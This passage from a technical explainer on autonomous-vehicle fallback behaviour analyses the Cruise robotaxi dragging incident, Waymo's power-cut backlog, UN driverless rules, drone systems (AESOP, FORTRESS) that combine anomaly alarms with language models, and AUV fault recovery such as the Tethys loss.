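The robotaxi pulled over because its software wrongly identified where the car had hit her. The software located impacts using the positions of objects it had been tracking just beforehand. The pedestrian was lying so close to the car that the laser scanners used for this could detect only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane, so the software recorded a side impact. If it had recorded a frontal impact, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was. The software treated side impacts as less severe, so the car moved to the outermost lane instead.

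The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, but its map showed the edge of that lane in the wrong place, so the software didn't count the position as a place to stop. Exponent names the misjudged impact as the root cause of the second movement and the map error as a contributing factor. The software had also stopped classifying her as a pedestrian, but this didn't change its response, because after a collision it treated anything that wasn't a vehicle as a possible person.

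The dragging could have gone on for much longer, because the car's software allowed it to travel up to 100 feet, according to the software engineer Dan Luu's notes on the wider investigation. One wheel was spinning against the pedestrian's legs, and the software stopped the car because it misdiagnosed the difference in wheel speeds as a failed sensor.

#### Could the robotaxi have avoided the harm?

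Koopman argues that the robotaxi had time to avoid hitting the woman at all. But Exponent calculated that, to avoid hitting her, it had to start braking no later than 0.78 seconds before impact, which was when she landed in the lane. The robotaxi would have needed to react instantly, and Exponent concludes that an attentive human driver would probably have hit her too.

Koopman's criticism of what the robotaxi did in the previous few seconds is harder to dismiss. It accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because it predicted she would be gone by the time it arrived. Nearly 5 seconds before the impact, the paths it predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but its planner checked only whether either of them would get in the robotaxi's way. Zheng and colleagues describe planners that keep a workable response to several possible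 futures until it is clear which one is happening. Such a planner could have slowed the robotaxi early, but only if its designers had included a collision between two other road users among those futures.

The second movement is the clearest mistake. Exponent says that an alert driver would have realised there had been an impact and investigated before driving on. The robotaxi waited a twentieth of a second before moving again. Koopman recommends waiting briefly for remote assistance after any collision, and in this case the staff connected within 5 seconds.

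The case for moving is that a stopped car can block traffic and ambulances, and Koopman suggests that earlier criticism of stranded Cruise cars may have influenced the design. But dragging a person is far worse than blocking a lane. If we assign a loss of 200 to dragging a person and 1 to blocking a lane for a minute, then by the formula for needless and missed switches, staying still is better whenever the chance that someone is under the car exceeds 1/201, or about 0.5%. The robotaxi had just driven over something that counted as a possible person under its own rules.

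Remote staff are also of little use if they don't pass on what they see. One operator later reported seeing the pedestrian thrown onto the bonnet. Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors called the emergency services, though a bystander did. Twenty minutes after the collision, Cruise's incident team classed it as minor. Its engineers first discussed the dragging in writing at 3:45 the next morning, more than six hours after it happened.

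#### What Cruise changed

California's Department of Motor Vehicles announced on 24 October 2023 that it had suspended Cruise's driverless permits with immediate effect (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). The department accused Cruise of not telling it about the second movement. Cruise's staff said they had played the full video at a meeting the day after the collision, but conceded that they hadn't pointed out the dragging and that a poor internet connection might have obscured it.

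Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers the software in 950 vehicles. Cruise updated the collision-detection program and said the new version would have kept the car where it was. The report doesn't mention the map error or any new rule to wait for remote staff, so the remedy it describes still depends on the software classifying the next unusual collision correctly.

Cruise estimated that the old software would cause a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, once every 10 to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet that drove 100 million miles, as Waymo's had by the end of 2025, would have one to ten such collisions on average. The range is wide because the rate of something that has happened only once is hard to estimate.

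### The United Nations' global rules

In June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The rules have two versions, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, because some countries approve vehicles before sale while others let manufacturers certify their own. Regulation No. 185's coverage includes cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). A first workshop on applying both versions was scheduled for 15 October 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

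A drafting official explains in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026) that the rules depend mainly on the manufacturer's safety management system, its documented argument that the vehicle is safe, and monitoring once vehicles are on the road. The rules rely less on fixed tests than Regulation No. 157's takeover time might suggest.

The drafters replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in one annex table of each version, according to GlobalAutoRegs and GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*. The new phrase is more accurate because it implies only that the fallback reduces the risk.

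But a better name doesn't guarantee that the car has stopped somewhere safe. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal from April, concerns the duty to report a failure to reach a mitigated risk condition. SAE noted that the draft required no such report if the car reached the condition in an unsafe place (a term the draft didn't define) or came into conflict with other road users on the way. On that reading, a car that parked itself on a level crossing would have completed its fallback, and so would the Cruise robotaxi, although other rules would presumably require a report of the injury. The drafters changed the fallback requirements again before the vote, so the adopted text may differ on this point.

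### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that the outage affected 130,000 customers at one point and that videos showed several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where each vehicle stops and then takes its turn. Sometimes a car first asks remote staff to confirm its choice. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was new, and says that they worked during smaller power cuts. This time, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some waited long enough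 to add to the congestion.

The 7,000 crossings show that the rule usually worked, but we can't tell how often it failed because Waymo's account doesn't include the number of requests, the length of the waits or the number of cars that got stuck.

#### Why a backlog forms so suddenly

Suppose, for illustration, that 800 robotaxis each reach a dark signal every 2 minutes and ask for help at 15% of them. Together they make 60 requests a minute. If 20 remote staff take 30 seconds over each request, they can answer only 40 a minute.

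The backlog doesn't grow forever, because a car that is waiting makes no new requests. If *Q* cars are waiting or getting an answer, the other 800 − *Q* make 0.075 requests a minute each, and the backlog levels off when requests match answers:

$$0.075\,(800-Q) = 40, \qquad Q \approx 267.$$

A third of the fleet is then stopped at any moment, and each request takes nearly 7 minutes from start to finish. If the cars asked at 7.5% of signals instead, they would make at most 30 requests a minute and the large backlog would disappear. Adding staff would also work, but the company would need at least 50% more people, and most of them would have little to do on an ordinary day.

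Staffing for the average number of requests works only if cars need help at different times. A power cut makes them all need help at once, just as one building can corrupt a whole series of satellite readings.

Stanford CIS, a law school research centre, observed that some stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first. That is difficult if the remote-assistance system treats each car separately. If staff answer requests in the order they arrive, they could give permission to a car that can't move while the car in front of it is still waiting for an answer.

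#### What Waymo changed

As the power cut went on, Waymo paused its service in the area. It told the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves.

Waymo has since started giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. When a car detects no light at a junction, either the signal is dead or the car's perception is faulty. A reported power cut makes a dead signal much more likely, so the car should have less need to request help. A flood or an earthquake could still lead many cars to request help with other problems. Waymo also said it would improve its emergency procedures and update its training for emergency crews.

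Limiting how long a car waits for an answer would cover more of these cases. For example, a car that has had no answer after 20 seconds could follow the four-way-stop rule if the junction is clear, or pull over if it isn't. This would have been a bad policy for the Cruise robotaxi, which had no reliable picture of what was underneath it. Waiting is worthwhile when a person can see something the car can't and moving could do serious harm, but a car with a sound rule and a clear view gains little from an answer.

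### Stopping in lane, pulling over or continuing slowly

Cruise's engineers had ranked the car's responses to internal malfunctions into five degraded states, which Exponent reproduces. In the first and mildest, the car works normally for the rest of the day. In the second, it finishes its trip under tighter limits and returns for repair. In the third, it pulls over. In the fourth, it slows gradually to a stop while steering away from dangerous places such as junctions. In the fifth, when it has lost its main driving system, it brakes quickly in its lane.

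This scale depends on how well the car can still drive. The robotaxi wasn't in any degraded state just before the collision, and afterwards it could still steer and accelerate, but it lacked accurate information about its surroundings. A choice of manoeuvre therefore has to take the surroundings into account as well.

| Response | Conditions that favour it | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in lane | The car has hit something, can't account for everyone nearby, or can't steer reliably | Traffic hits it from behind, or it blocks an ambulance |
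| Pull over | Steering and sensing still work, the space beside the road is clear, and traffic is fast | The car hits or drags someone on the way |
| Continue slowly | The fault is limited, a tested speed limit covers it, and stopping here would be dangerous | A second fault, or a first fault worse than diagnosed |

Continuing slowly is safe only if the car can stop within the distance it can still see, counting the distance it travels before the brakes respond. With 20 m of clear view, a half-second delay and braking of 5 m/s², the maximum speed is 11.9 m/s, or about 43 km/h. That would be reasonable on many city streets, but on a motorway the difference in speed from other traffic could cause a crash. The calculation also assumes that anything ahead is stationary, so the car would have to go slower if something might come towards it.

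A car can also use the three responses in sequence. If it loses a sensor in a tunnel, it can continue slowly to the exit and pull over there. After a collision, a car should stop in its lane, connect to a person who can check the cameras, and pull over only once that person confirms that nobody is under the car or in its way.

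## Drones: a fast alarm and a slow language model

A drone over a city has to keep flying while it waits for a language model's advice, which may take several seconds, whereas a robotaxi that stops after a collision can wait for a person to look through its cameras.

The car approaching a wall shows how much room those seconds take up. With a decision every 0.1 seconds, its supervisor had to switch about 43 m from the wall. With a decision that takes 3 seconds, the same formula gives

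$$\frac{20^2}{2\times 5}+\left(1+\frac{3}{5}\right)\left(20\times 3+\tfrac{1}{2}\times 3\times 3^2\right)\approx 158 \text{ m}.$$

Most of that distance is needed in case the primary controller accelerates to 29 m/s before the answer arrives. If the supervisor holds the car at 20 m/s during the wait, 100 m is enough, and if it brakes gently at 2 m/s², about 71 m is. A supervisor can therefore give a slow model more time to answer by restricting what the vehicle does during the wait.

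A drone has the further problem that flying towards one possible landing site can put another out of reach. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes AESOP, a system that keeps the options reachable until a language model has chosen between them. The team, from Stanford University and the chip company NVIDIA, combined a fast alarm, a slow language model and a planner that allows for the model's delay.

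### An alarm that measures how unusual a scene is

AESOP deals with hazards that a drone's ordinary instruments don't measure. For example, a drone may locate its landing pad exactly but shouldn't land there if the pad is on fire. Nobody can list every such hazard in advance, so the alarm flags scenes that differ from the drone's past observations.

An object detector first lists the objects in the camera image, such as "a bicycle tyre on the ground". The software puts this list into a short text about the drone and its task. An embedding model, a language model that outputs a list of numbers instead of a reply, then converts the text into a vector. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. Before the flight, engineers convert descriptions from past normal flights into vectors in the same way and store them.

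During the flight, the software compares the current vector $e_t$ with each stored vector $e_i$ and computes a score:

$$s(e_t) = -\max_i \frac{e_i^{\top}e_t}{\lVert e_i\rVert\,\lVert e_t\rVert}.$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. A scene that closely matches a past one might score −0.97, and a stranger scene −0.82. (Most of the team's tests used the five closest matches instead of one, which made little difference once the stored descriptions covered enough of normal operation.)

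The alarm sounds when the score exceeds a threshold. Engineers set the threshold by scoring each normal observation against all the others and taking a quantile of those scores. They leave each observation out of its own comparison because it would match itself perfectly. If they choose the 95th percentile, 95% of the normal observations score at or below the threshold.

With a 95th-percentile threshold, about 5% of normal scenes set off the alarm. If the delivery drone checked five times a second and the checks were independent, it would get a false alarm every 4 seconds on average. If each one led to a 3-second wait, the drone would spend 43% of its flight waiting. An object that stays in view can also trigger the alarm again as soon as the language model has classified it as harmless. Sinha and colleagues suggest that future versions learn from the model's answers so that the same object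 doesn't trigger the alarm twice.

They also suggest setting the threshold by conformal prediction, a statistical method that can guarantee a maximum false-alarm rate. The guarantee assumes the order of the observations doesn't matter. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), which uses the method on two-armed robots, warns that this assumption rarely holds in deployment. Successive readings from a robot are correlated, and worn parts or drifting sensors change what normal readings look like.

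### The language model's choice

An alarm means only that the scene is unusual. A keyboard on the ground is unusual, but the drone can ignore it. AESOP therefore sends the scene description to a larger language model, along with a list of fallbacks, which are protective actions such as landing in an empty field or a car park. The model evaluates each object in turn, then outputs either one fallback or an instruction to continue.

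Other machines now use the same division of labour. In *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026), a statistical alarm monitors a robot's camera images, and a model that can interpret images then separates harmless oddities from real failures.

### Keeping the fallbacks within reach

AESOP's planner recalculates the drone's route several times a second. Each time, it computes a normal plan to the destination and a separate plan for each available fallback. Engineers chose a recovery region for each fallback beforehand. This is an area where the drone can remain, for instance on the ground or hovering in a holding zone.

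Let $u^i_t$ be the command at time *t* in the plan for fallback *i*, with $i=0$ for the normal plan. Let $x^i$ be the drone's predicted state under that plan and $\mathcal{X}^i_R$ the fallback's recovery region. The plans look *T* steps ahead, and the language model has at most *K* steps to answer. As well as obeying the drone's physical limits, the plans must satisfy

$$x^i_{t+T+1}\in\mathcal{X}^i_R,\qquad u^i_t=u^0_t,\qquad u^i_{t:t+K}=u^j_{t:t+K}\quad\text{for all fallbacks } i,j.$$

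The condition on $x^i$ makes each fallback plan end in its recovery region. The middle condition gives the normal plan and the fallback plans the same next command, so one more step of normal flight keeps every fallback available. The last condition makes all the fallback plans identical for *K* steps, after which they can branch. While the drone flies this shared part, it can still follow any fallback on the list, so it stays inside several recoverable sets at once.

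In an illustrative example that ignores turning time, two landing sites are 50 m apart, and the drone is midway between them, flying towards the second at its top speed of 5 m/s. The planner looks 10 seconds ahead and allows the language model 4 seconds to respond. If the drone keeps flying at that speed for 4 seconds, it will be 45 m from the first site, which is 9 seconds away when only 6 remain. To keep both sites available, it must be within 30 m of each after 4 seconds, so it can advance by no more than 5 m. The constraints therefore make the drone slow down after an alarm without a separate rule telling it to.

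When the alarm sounds, the planner freezes the list of fallbacks and starts counting down *K* and *T*. Once the model answers, the drone either commits to the chosen fallback or speeds up again and resumes its delivery.

### Late answers and wrong answers

Sinha and colleagues prove that the drone always stays within its limits and has at least one reachable fallback. If the language model picks a fallback, the drone reaches it within *T* + 1 steps of the alarm. They assume that a feasible plan exists at the start, that the drone moves as the planner's model predicts, that it can stay in each recovery region, and that the language model answers within *K* steps.

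Cloud services don't guarantee the last of these. Before flying a real drone, the team timed 500 calls to GPT-3.5 Turbo, the OpenAI model they used for the choice. The calls averaged 3.1 seconds, and the team set *K* to 4.3 seconds, which covered 95% of them. No answer arrived late during their flights. But if one call in 20 takes longer than *K*, the chance of at least one late answer in ten independent alarms is about 40%.

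The team do not say what the drone should do in that case. Once the shared part of the plans runs out, the drone has to follow one branch, and the model may then choose a fallback on another. The drone could commit to a default fallback just before the deadline, while every fallback is still reachable, much as the ship in *Foundation models on the bridge* holds its position.

A wrong answer is harder to guard against because the planner carries it out. If the model chooses a field full of people, the theorem guarantees that the drone will reach it. The theorem doesn't cover whether the alarm sounds, whether the object detector described the scene correctly, or whether a car park that was empty when engineers listed it is still empty. It guarantees only one reachable fallback during normal flight, so the model may sometimes have only one option.

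The riskiest wrong answer is "continue", because it cancels the alarm. *Uncertainty-Aware Sequential Decision Rules for Event-Triggered LLM Invocation in Streaming Systems* (2026) examined 1,600 diagnoses that language models made after alarms. It classed 20 as safety-critical because the model rated the problem low or medium severity despite a high anomaly score. It proposes a cross-check that escalates automatically when the score is high but the severity rating is low. In AESOP, a similar rule could block "continue" after a very high score, but it would also cause needless switches, since an extremely unusual scene can be harmless.

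### What the 2024 tests found

AESOP's results come from models that are now several generations old, so its accuracy figures are out of date, but the comparisons between its components are still informative.

The largest test used 18,400 written scenes that an air taxi might encounter. With its threshold at the 95th percentile, the fast alarm classified 93% of scenes correctly using MPNet, a small embedding model with 110 million parameters, and 94% using the much larger Mistral. GPT-4, reasoning step by step, classified 86% correctly. The comparison favored the alarm, which used stored descriptions of normal flights that GPT-4 didn't have. Without enough variety in those descriptions, the alarm could mistake a dangerous flock of birds for the single flying bird in a stored description.

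The team then gave language models the unusual scenes and asked whether the aircraft should continue or use a fallback.

| Model | Hazards recognised | Harmless oddities treated as hazards | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 52% | 46% | 52% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 97% | 54% | 73% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, step by step | 82% | 28% | 77% |
| GPT-4 | 65% | 6% | 79% |
| GPT-4, step by step | 89% | 10% | 90% |

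Even the best of these, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning, would have missed one hazard in nine. It also took 18.9 seconds on average to respond when the team called it from the computer used for the real drone. A car at 20 m/s would travel nearly 380 m in that time. The real flights used GPT-3.5 with step-by-step reasoning, which had been right only 77% of the time on the written scenes.

#### Simulated and real drones

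In 500 simulated flights, a hazard appeared at a random moment and the model took up to 1.5 seconds to choose a landing region. With AESOP's planner, the drone reached the chosen region every time. A planner that kept fallback plans ready but did not account for the model's delay succeeded in 23% of flights. One that began planning a fallback only after the model answered succeeded in 15%.

The gap shows how much harm a delay of a second and a half can do, even to a drone limited to 1.5 m/s along each axis. The 100% success rate is less informative. The theorem already predicted it, because the simulated model always answered in time, and a flight counted as a success if the drone reached the region the model chose, whether or not that choice was sensible.

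The real drone had to land on a red box in a cluttered room, but could divert to a blue box or hover in a holding zone. It landed on the blue box when another drone was on the red one, and went to the holding zone when drones occupied both. The drone had seen other drones on the ground during normal flights, but the alarm still detected one on the landing spot. A keyboard also set off the alarm, and the language model correctly chose to continue.

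On the drone's computer, an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Orin, object detection and the MPNet embedding together took 0.053 seconds, or 18.8 checks a second, which the team round up to 20. The whole control loop could run about ten times a second. The parts worked together on real hardware in these flights, but there were only a few scenarios, the drone flew at under 1 m/s, and a motion-capture system in the room tracked its position. At that speed the drone covers at most 4.3 m while it waits. The delivery drone, at 15 m/s, would cover about 65 m if it didn't slow down.

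#### Driving scenes

The team also tested the alarm on simulated driving scenes with two kinds of anomaly: a stop sign printed on a billboard and a lorry carrying traffic lights that weren't in use. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of anomalies caught and the share of normal scenes left unflagged. The alarm scored 95% with Mistral and 82% with MPNet, while a version of GPT-4 that could read the images directly scored 90%.

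The 95% was measured after the team replaced the object detector's mistakes with the true list of objects in each scene. With the detector's own output, Mistral reached only about 70%, mainly because the detector often described ordinary simulated stop signs as "images of stop signs", which made them sound like the billboard. The researchers expect the detector to do better on real roads, where images look more like its training data, but neither the alarm nor the planner can correct the mistakes it does make.

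The speed figure and the best accuracy figure also come from different models. Mistral took 0.32 seconds per scene on the drone's computer, so with object detection it could check only about three scenes a second. MPNet, the fast model, did worse as the number of objects in view increased.

An alternative embedding, computed directly from the images instead of text, scored 90% on familiar routes. When the researchers removed those routes from its stored experience, its false-alarm rate rose from 5% to 57% because new scenery looked like an anomaly.

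The drone will not respond to a hazard that either the alarm or the language model misses. If the alarm caught 95% of hazards and the model recognised 89% of those, the drone would respond to only about 85% of hazards, even with a perfect planner.

### FORTRESS: preparing before the alarm

AESOP can send a drone only to places that engineers listed beforehand. FORTRESS, from an overlapping team, finds landing sites during the flight and moves the slow reasoning to a time when nothing is wrong. Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, describe how it works:

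1. Engineers write general descriptions of fallbacks, such as "empty, horizontal building roofs". During normal flight, a model that can read images marks matching points in the camera picture, and the software stores their positions. Each query takes about 5.8 seconds.
2. Another model lists about ten general dangers for the area, such as "Near Human" or "High Temperature". This takes 4 to 16 seconds, depending on the model, and the software can do it before take-off.
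3. An embedding model converts each danger into a vector, and the software sets a threshold for it using descriptions of safe scenes. This takes another 4 to 5 seconds.
4. When an alarm sounds, the software checks nearby places against the stored dangers in about 0.01 seconds. It then plans a route to a stored landing site in about 1.3 seconds.

For a place *x*, a danger *φ* and a distance *d*, defined as 1 minus the cosine similarity, the software treats the place as unsafe if

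$$d(e_x, e_\varphi) < \Delta_\varphi.$$

Here $e_x$ is the vector for the objects near *x*, and the threshold $\Delta_\varphi$ is set so that a chosen share of the safe descriptions falls outside the danger zone. The method can detect combinations that are risky even though each object is harmless alone. When run on a four-legged robot in a room under construction, it accepted a person and a ladder separately but matched a person on a ladder to "Worker Injury".

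Checking for more dangers can cause more false alarms. If the software sets each danger's threshold to flag 2% of safe descriptions, ten dangers could together flag up to 20%, though overlaps would usually make the total lower. As the researchers asked for more dangers, up to 50, the method generally got better at separating safe scenes from unsafe ones, then levelled off. They measured this across all possible thresholds, so the result doesn't show how often a particular setting would raise a false alarm.

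#### Compared with asking a model directly

Ganai and colleagues compared this method with asking a language model directly whether each scene was safe. They used written scenes for boats and cars, and data from the four-legged robot. The figures are balanced accuracies.

| Method | Boat | Car | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORTRESS with Voyage AI embeddings | 97% | 89% | 73% |
| FORTRESS with Qwen2 embeddings | 72% | 78% | 90% |
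| FORTRESS with OpenAI embeddings | 81% | 90% | 66% |
| Asking GPT-4o | 76% | 61% | 64% |
| Asking o3-mini | 83% | 83% | 87% |
| Asking o4-mini | 76% | 86% | 85% |

FORTRESS has the best score in every column, but with a different embedding model each time. An engineer has to choose one before knowing which will do best. FORTRESS with Voyage AI embeddings averages 86% over the three datasets and o3-mini averages 84%, so most of the lead disappears if the same embedding model is used for all three. A team with labelled hazards from its own site could test several embedding models first, but FORTRESS is meant for places where such examples are scarce.

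Balanced accuracy also doesn't show which mistakes each method makes. On the robot data, FORTRESS with Qwen2 caught 82% of the hazards and wrongly flagged 2% of the safe scenes. The language model o4-mini caught every hazard but flagged 30% of the safe scenes. Using the losses given earlier for the delivery drone, 100 for a crash and 5 for a needless return, o4-mini would have the lower average loss if more than about 7% of the scenes were hazardous. A hazard rate that high is plausible for the scenes that follow an alarm, but less so for a whole flight.

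The stronger case for FORTRESS is its speed. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, took about 3 seconds per question. A planner may have to check hundreds of points along a route, which is practical at FORTRESS's 0.01 seconds each but not at 3 seconds.

#### Flights and guarantee

In a simulated city, FORTRESS found a safe plan to land on a roof more than 90% of the time. It did better than a planner based on AESOP, which flew close to a fire engine and a rooftop party. The AESOP version checks for physical obstacles but not for what they mean. Both used the same route planner and FORTRESS's method of finding landing sites, so the test measures the value of the danger zones, not of AESOP's method of waiting for an answer. On a real drone, FORTRESS rejected model buildings with a fire, construction work and parked vehicles, and landed on a roof garden.

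FORTRESS also has a theorem, about the route. The planner widens each danger zone of radius *l* by a margin *m* that is larger than the drone's greatest tracking error *ε*. A straight leg between two waypoints could still cut across the edge of the zone, so its length must be less than

$$2\sqrt{(l+m)^2-(l+\varepsilon)^2}.$$

With a 1.5 m zone, a 20 cm margin and a 10 cm error, each leg has to be shorter than about 1.15 m. A similar limit ensures that the drone enters the landing area. The theorem guarantees that the drone stays out of the zones the software has drawn, but the software draws no zone around a hazard it fails to recognise.

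Unlike AESOP, FORTRESS has no constraint that keeps the landing sites reachable while it calculates. At full speed, the delivery drone would fly nearly 20 m further during the 1.3 seconds of planning. The stored sites can also go out of date, so in the simulation the drone repeated its object detection as it approached and replanned if a roof was occupied.

### Choosing the right fallback

If the planner can reach any fallback on the list, safety depends on the choice. In *Safety Monitoring for Autonomous Systems using Introspective LLMs*, an undergraduate thesis at Princeton, Pazhetam (2025) tested this choice by having a language model decide whether a scene was hazardous, select a suitable fallback and predict which set of fallbacks would be feasible. Pazhetam found that "introspective planning", which grounds the model's reasoning in prior knowledge, improved both accuracy and the selection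 of safe fallbacks compared with unaided answers. The abstract doesn't give the size of the improvement. Predicting a set suits a planner like AESOP's, because the planner could pick whichever acceptable fallback it can still reach.

Another approach is to query the language model twice. *Drones that Think on their Feet* (Ortiz, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated drone that finds flat surfaces with its camera and sends up to five pictures of them to the model. The model ranks the surfaces by flatness and nearby hazards. The drone flies to the top-ranked surface, and the model then checks a close-up before the final descent, in case a pedestrian or a car has moved in. The second query adds another delay, but the drone is already above the site by then, and the close-up is a better picture than the one used for the first choice.

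Ortiz and colleagues tested three sizes of GPT-5 as stand-ins for models on the drone, at a ground station and in the cloud. They point out that a cloud model is the most capable but becomes useless if the drone loses its connection during the emergency. Their instructions require the model always to return a valid choice. This keeps the drone from getting stuck without a decision, but it could lead the model to pick the least bad of five bad surfaces, so taking the second look becomes more important.

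In *Foundation models on the bridge*, a model chooses a ship's route after an alarm adapted from AESOP's. The model receives the camera image with a few numbered routes drawn on it, all over open water, and either picks one or keeps the ship where it is. In tests on 40 harbour scenes, models that answered in under 10 seconds did nearly as well at scene understanding as slower ones, and the choices matched human judgements more closely than rules based only on geometry did. In scenes with a fire, the chosen routes took the ship further from the flames.

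Ten seconds would be too long for most drones, but the ship's manoeuvre only has to keep the ship safe until a remote operator takes over. The researchers cite experiments on highly automated inland vessels which suggest that this handover can take more than 20 seconds.

### Delay in newer models

Models have improved a great deal since AESOP, but measurements from 2026 still show delays of seconds. *Vision-Language Models as copilots for Autonomous UAV Navigation* (2026) compared models that guide a drone from its camera images. The fastest, Moondream 2, averaged 0.7 seconds but didn't complete its missions reliably. Llama 3.2 Vision averaged 5.7 seconds, with peaks of 8.4. A planner like AESOP's would have to allow for the peaks, during which the delivery drone could travel about 125 m. The most capable models may also have to run in the cloud, which adds delay. *A Multimodal Large Language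 Model-Driven Framework for Context-Aware UAV Emergency Landing Site* (2026) describes a system that checks possible landing sites for crowds and temporary structures, and lists cloud delay as a limitation.

*Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows what can happen when a design doesn't allow for the delay. It timed large driving models on a single graphics processor at 0.49 to 4.1 seconds per frame. In simulated drives with a deadline of half a second or less, the car repeated its previous command whenever a model was late. One model kept driving and crashed, and another never started moving. The paper recommends excluding any model that misses the deadline on the hardware it will run on, rather than only lowering its score.

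Other designs keep the slow model out of the fast control loop. In *Bridging Large-Model Reasoning and Real-Time Control via Agentic Fast-Slow Planning* (2026), a vehicle's controller follows a simple local route in ordinary conditions and a route from a cloud model in difficult ones. *Steins;Gate Drive* (2026) forecasts several possible futures and has a language model choose between them ahead of time. Forecasts of about 4 seconds were long enough to cover the model's delay. The car did not collide at any of the five forecast lengths tested. However, its average speed fell from 73 km/h with 1-second forecasts to 50 km/h with 12-second ones, because it drove more cautiously as its plans became outdated.

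## Underwater vehicles: diagnosing a fault and deciding whether to abort

An autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV) often can't reach anyone, whereas a drone waiting for a language model can usually still reach its pilot by radio. *A Layered View of LLM Support in Underwater Robotics* (Celi, Zacchini and Ferri, 2026) describes low-bandwidth communication, missing measurements, uncertain position and few chances for people to intervene during a mission. The vehicle therefore has to decide for itself whether to continue or abort.

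An autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV) aborts by giving up its mission and surfacing, if necessary by dropping a weight. NOAA Fisheries describes an underwater glider whose pump failed at around 240 m. The glider sank until it passed 1,005 m, where it ejected its emergency weight and floated back up without needing to diagnose the pump fault.

But surfacing only helps if there is open water above. Autosub2, a British research vehicle, disappeared under an Antarctic ice shelf. Strutt (2006), in *Report of the inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 under the Fimbulisen*, explains that nobody could recover the vehicle to examine it, so the inquiry estimated how likely different causes were. It judged an abort command and a loss of power equally likely.

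Most AUVs abort according to fixed rules, for example when a critical subsystem stops responding or the vehicle goes too deep. *Detection of Unanticipated Faults for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles Using Online Topic Models* (Raanan, Bellingham and colleagues, 2018) calls this approach error-prone, because developers rarely know the vehicle's full state and context when they write the rules.

### A battery that slid forward

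In September 2013, an AUV called Tethys was surveying Monterey Bay in California. It adjusted its pitch partly by moving its battery pack, which made up about a third of its weight, forwards and backwards along a screw. Raanan, Bellingham and colleagues (2015) report in *A Real-time Vertical Plane Flight Anomaly Detection System* that the screw mechanism failed at the surface. On the next dive, the vehicle was so nose-heavy that it pitched down more than 30 degrees. It moved its elevators, the horizontal control surfaces at the tail, as far as they would go, but still hit the bottom.

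The software on Tethys identified a loss of vertical control about 53 minutes into the dive. It then inflated the buoyancy system and dropped the emergency weight, but the vehicle's steep angle and running propeller kept it from surfacing. Tethys washed up on a beach 8 km away 27 hours later.

The engineers then wrote a detector that compares the vehicle's intended motion with its actual motion. It raises an alarm if, for example, the elevators are pulling the nose up hard but the nose stays too far down for three consecutive 5-second periods. On the recorded data from the accident, it raised the alarm about a minute into the dive. But it could only have shown that Tethys wasn't responding, not that the battery was the cause or what to do next.

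Dropping the weight is also hard to undo. In February 2015, a sister vehicle dropped its weight at the surface to improve its satellite reception, and operators then told it to resume its survey. Without the weight, its tail was too buoyant, and the vehicle dived at more than 40 degrees nose-down until it had pumped enough oil out of its bladder to regain control.

### How much shift the elevator can correct

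*A Simulation Platform for AUV Fault Recovery*, from Johns Hopkins University, tests whether a language model can diagnose a fault like the one on Tethys and choose the right response. The platform, SPAR, simulates Odyssey II, an older AUV from which Tethys inherited some of its software.

An AUV's centre of gravity normally sits below its centre of buoyancy, so it rights itself like a weighted toy. If mass moves forward by Δ*x*, the turning effect at a nose-up pitch of θ is

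$$M = -W\,(BG\sin\theta + \Delta x\cos\theta),$$

where *W* is the vehicle's weight and *BG* is the vertical distance between the two centres. Without help from the elevator, the vehicle settles where *M* is zero, at a nose-down angle whose tangent is Δ*x*/*BG*. If *BG* were 5 cm, say, a shift of half a centimetre would tip the nose down by about 6 degrees, and a shift of 5 cm would tip it by 45.

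The elevator can oppose this until the fin stalls or reaches its stop at 30 degrees. Its force grows roughly with the square of the vehicle's speed. The researchers measured the largest shift the elevator could hold at each speed. Dividing the actual shift by that limit gives the authority ratio. If the ratio is below 1, the vehicle can trim out the fault and continue, but if it is above 1, the vehicle can't hold its pitch and should abort.

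| Flight phase | Speed | Largest shift the elevator can hold | Ratio for a 0.5 cm shift | Ratio for a 5 cm shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descent | 1.45 m/s | 4.0 cm | 0.125 | 1.25 |
| Cruise | 1.13 m/s | 2.4 cm | 0.21 | 2.08 |

The elevator therefore comes much closer to correcting the same 5 cm shift during the faster descent. If the square law still held, it could correct the shift at a little over 1.6 m/s.

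### From the anomaly flag to a new mission

Ordinary control software operates the simulated vehicle throughout, and the language model comes in only after something goes wrong:

1. A detector watches four sensor channels. It ignores small deviations, waits for larger ones to persist, verifies them and then raises an anomaly flag.
2. The software writes a prompt with the symptom, recent sensor readings, actuator status, remaining power and mission goals. It adds an engineering reference on eight subjects, such as buoyancy, propulsion and stability. The prompt doesn't name the fault, and no sensor measures where the mass is.
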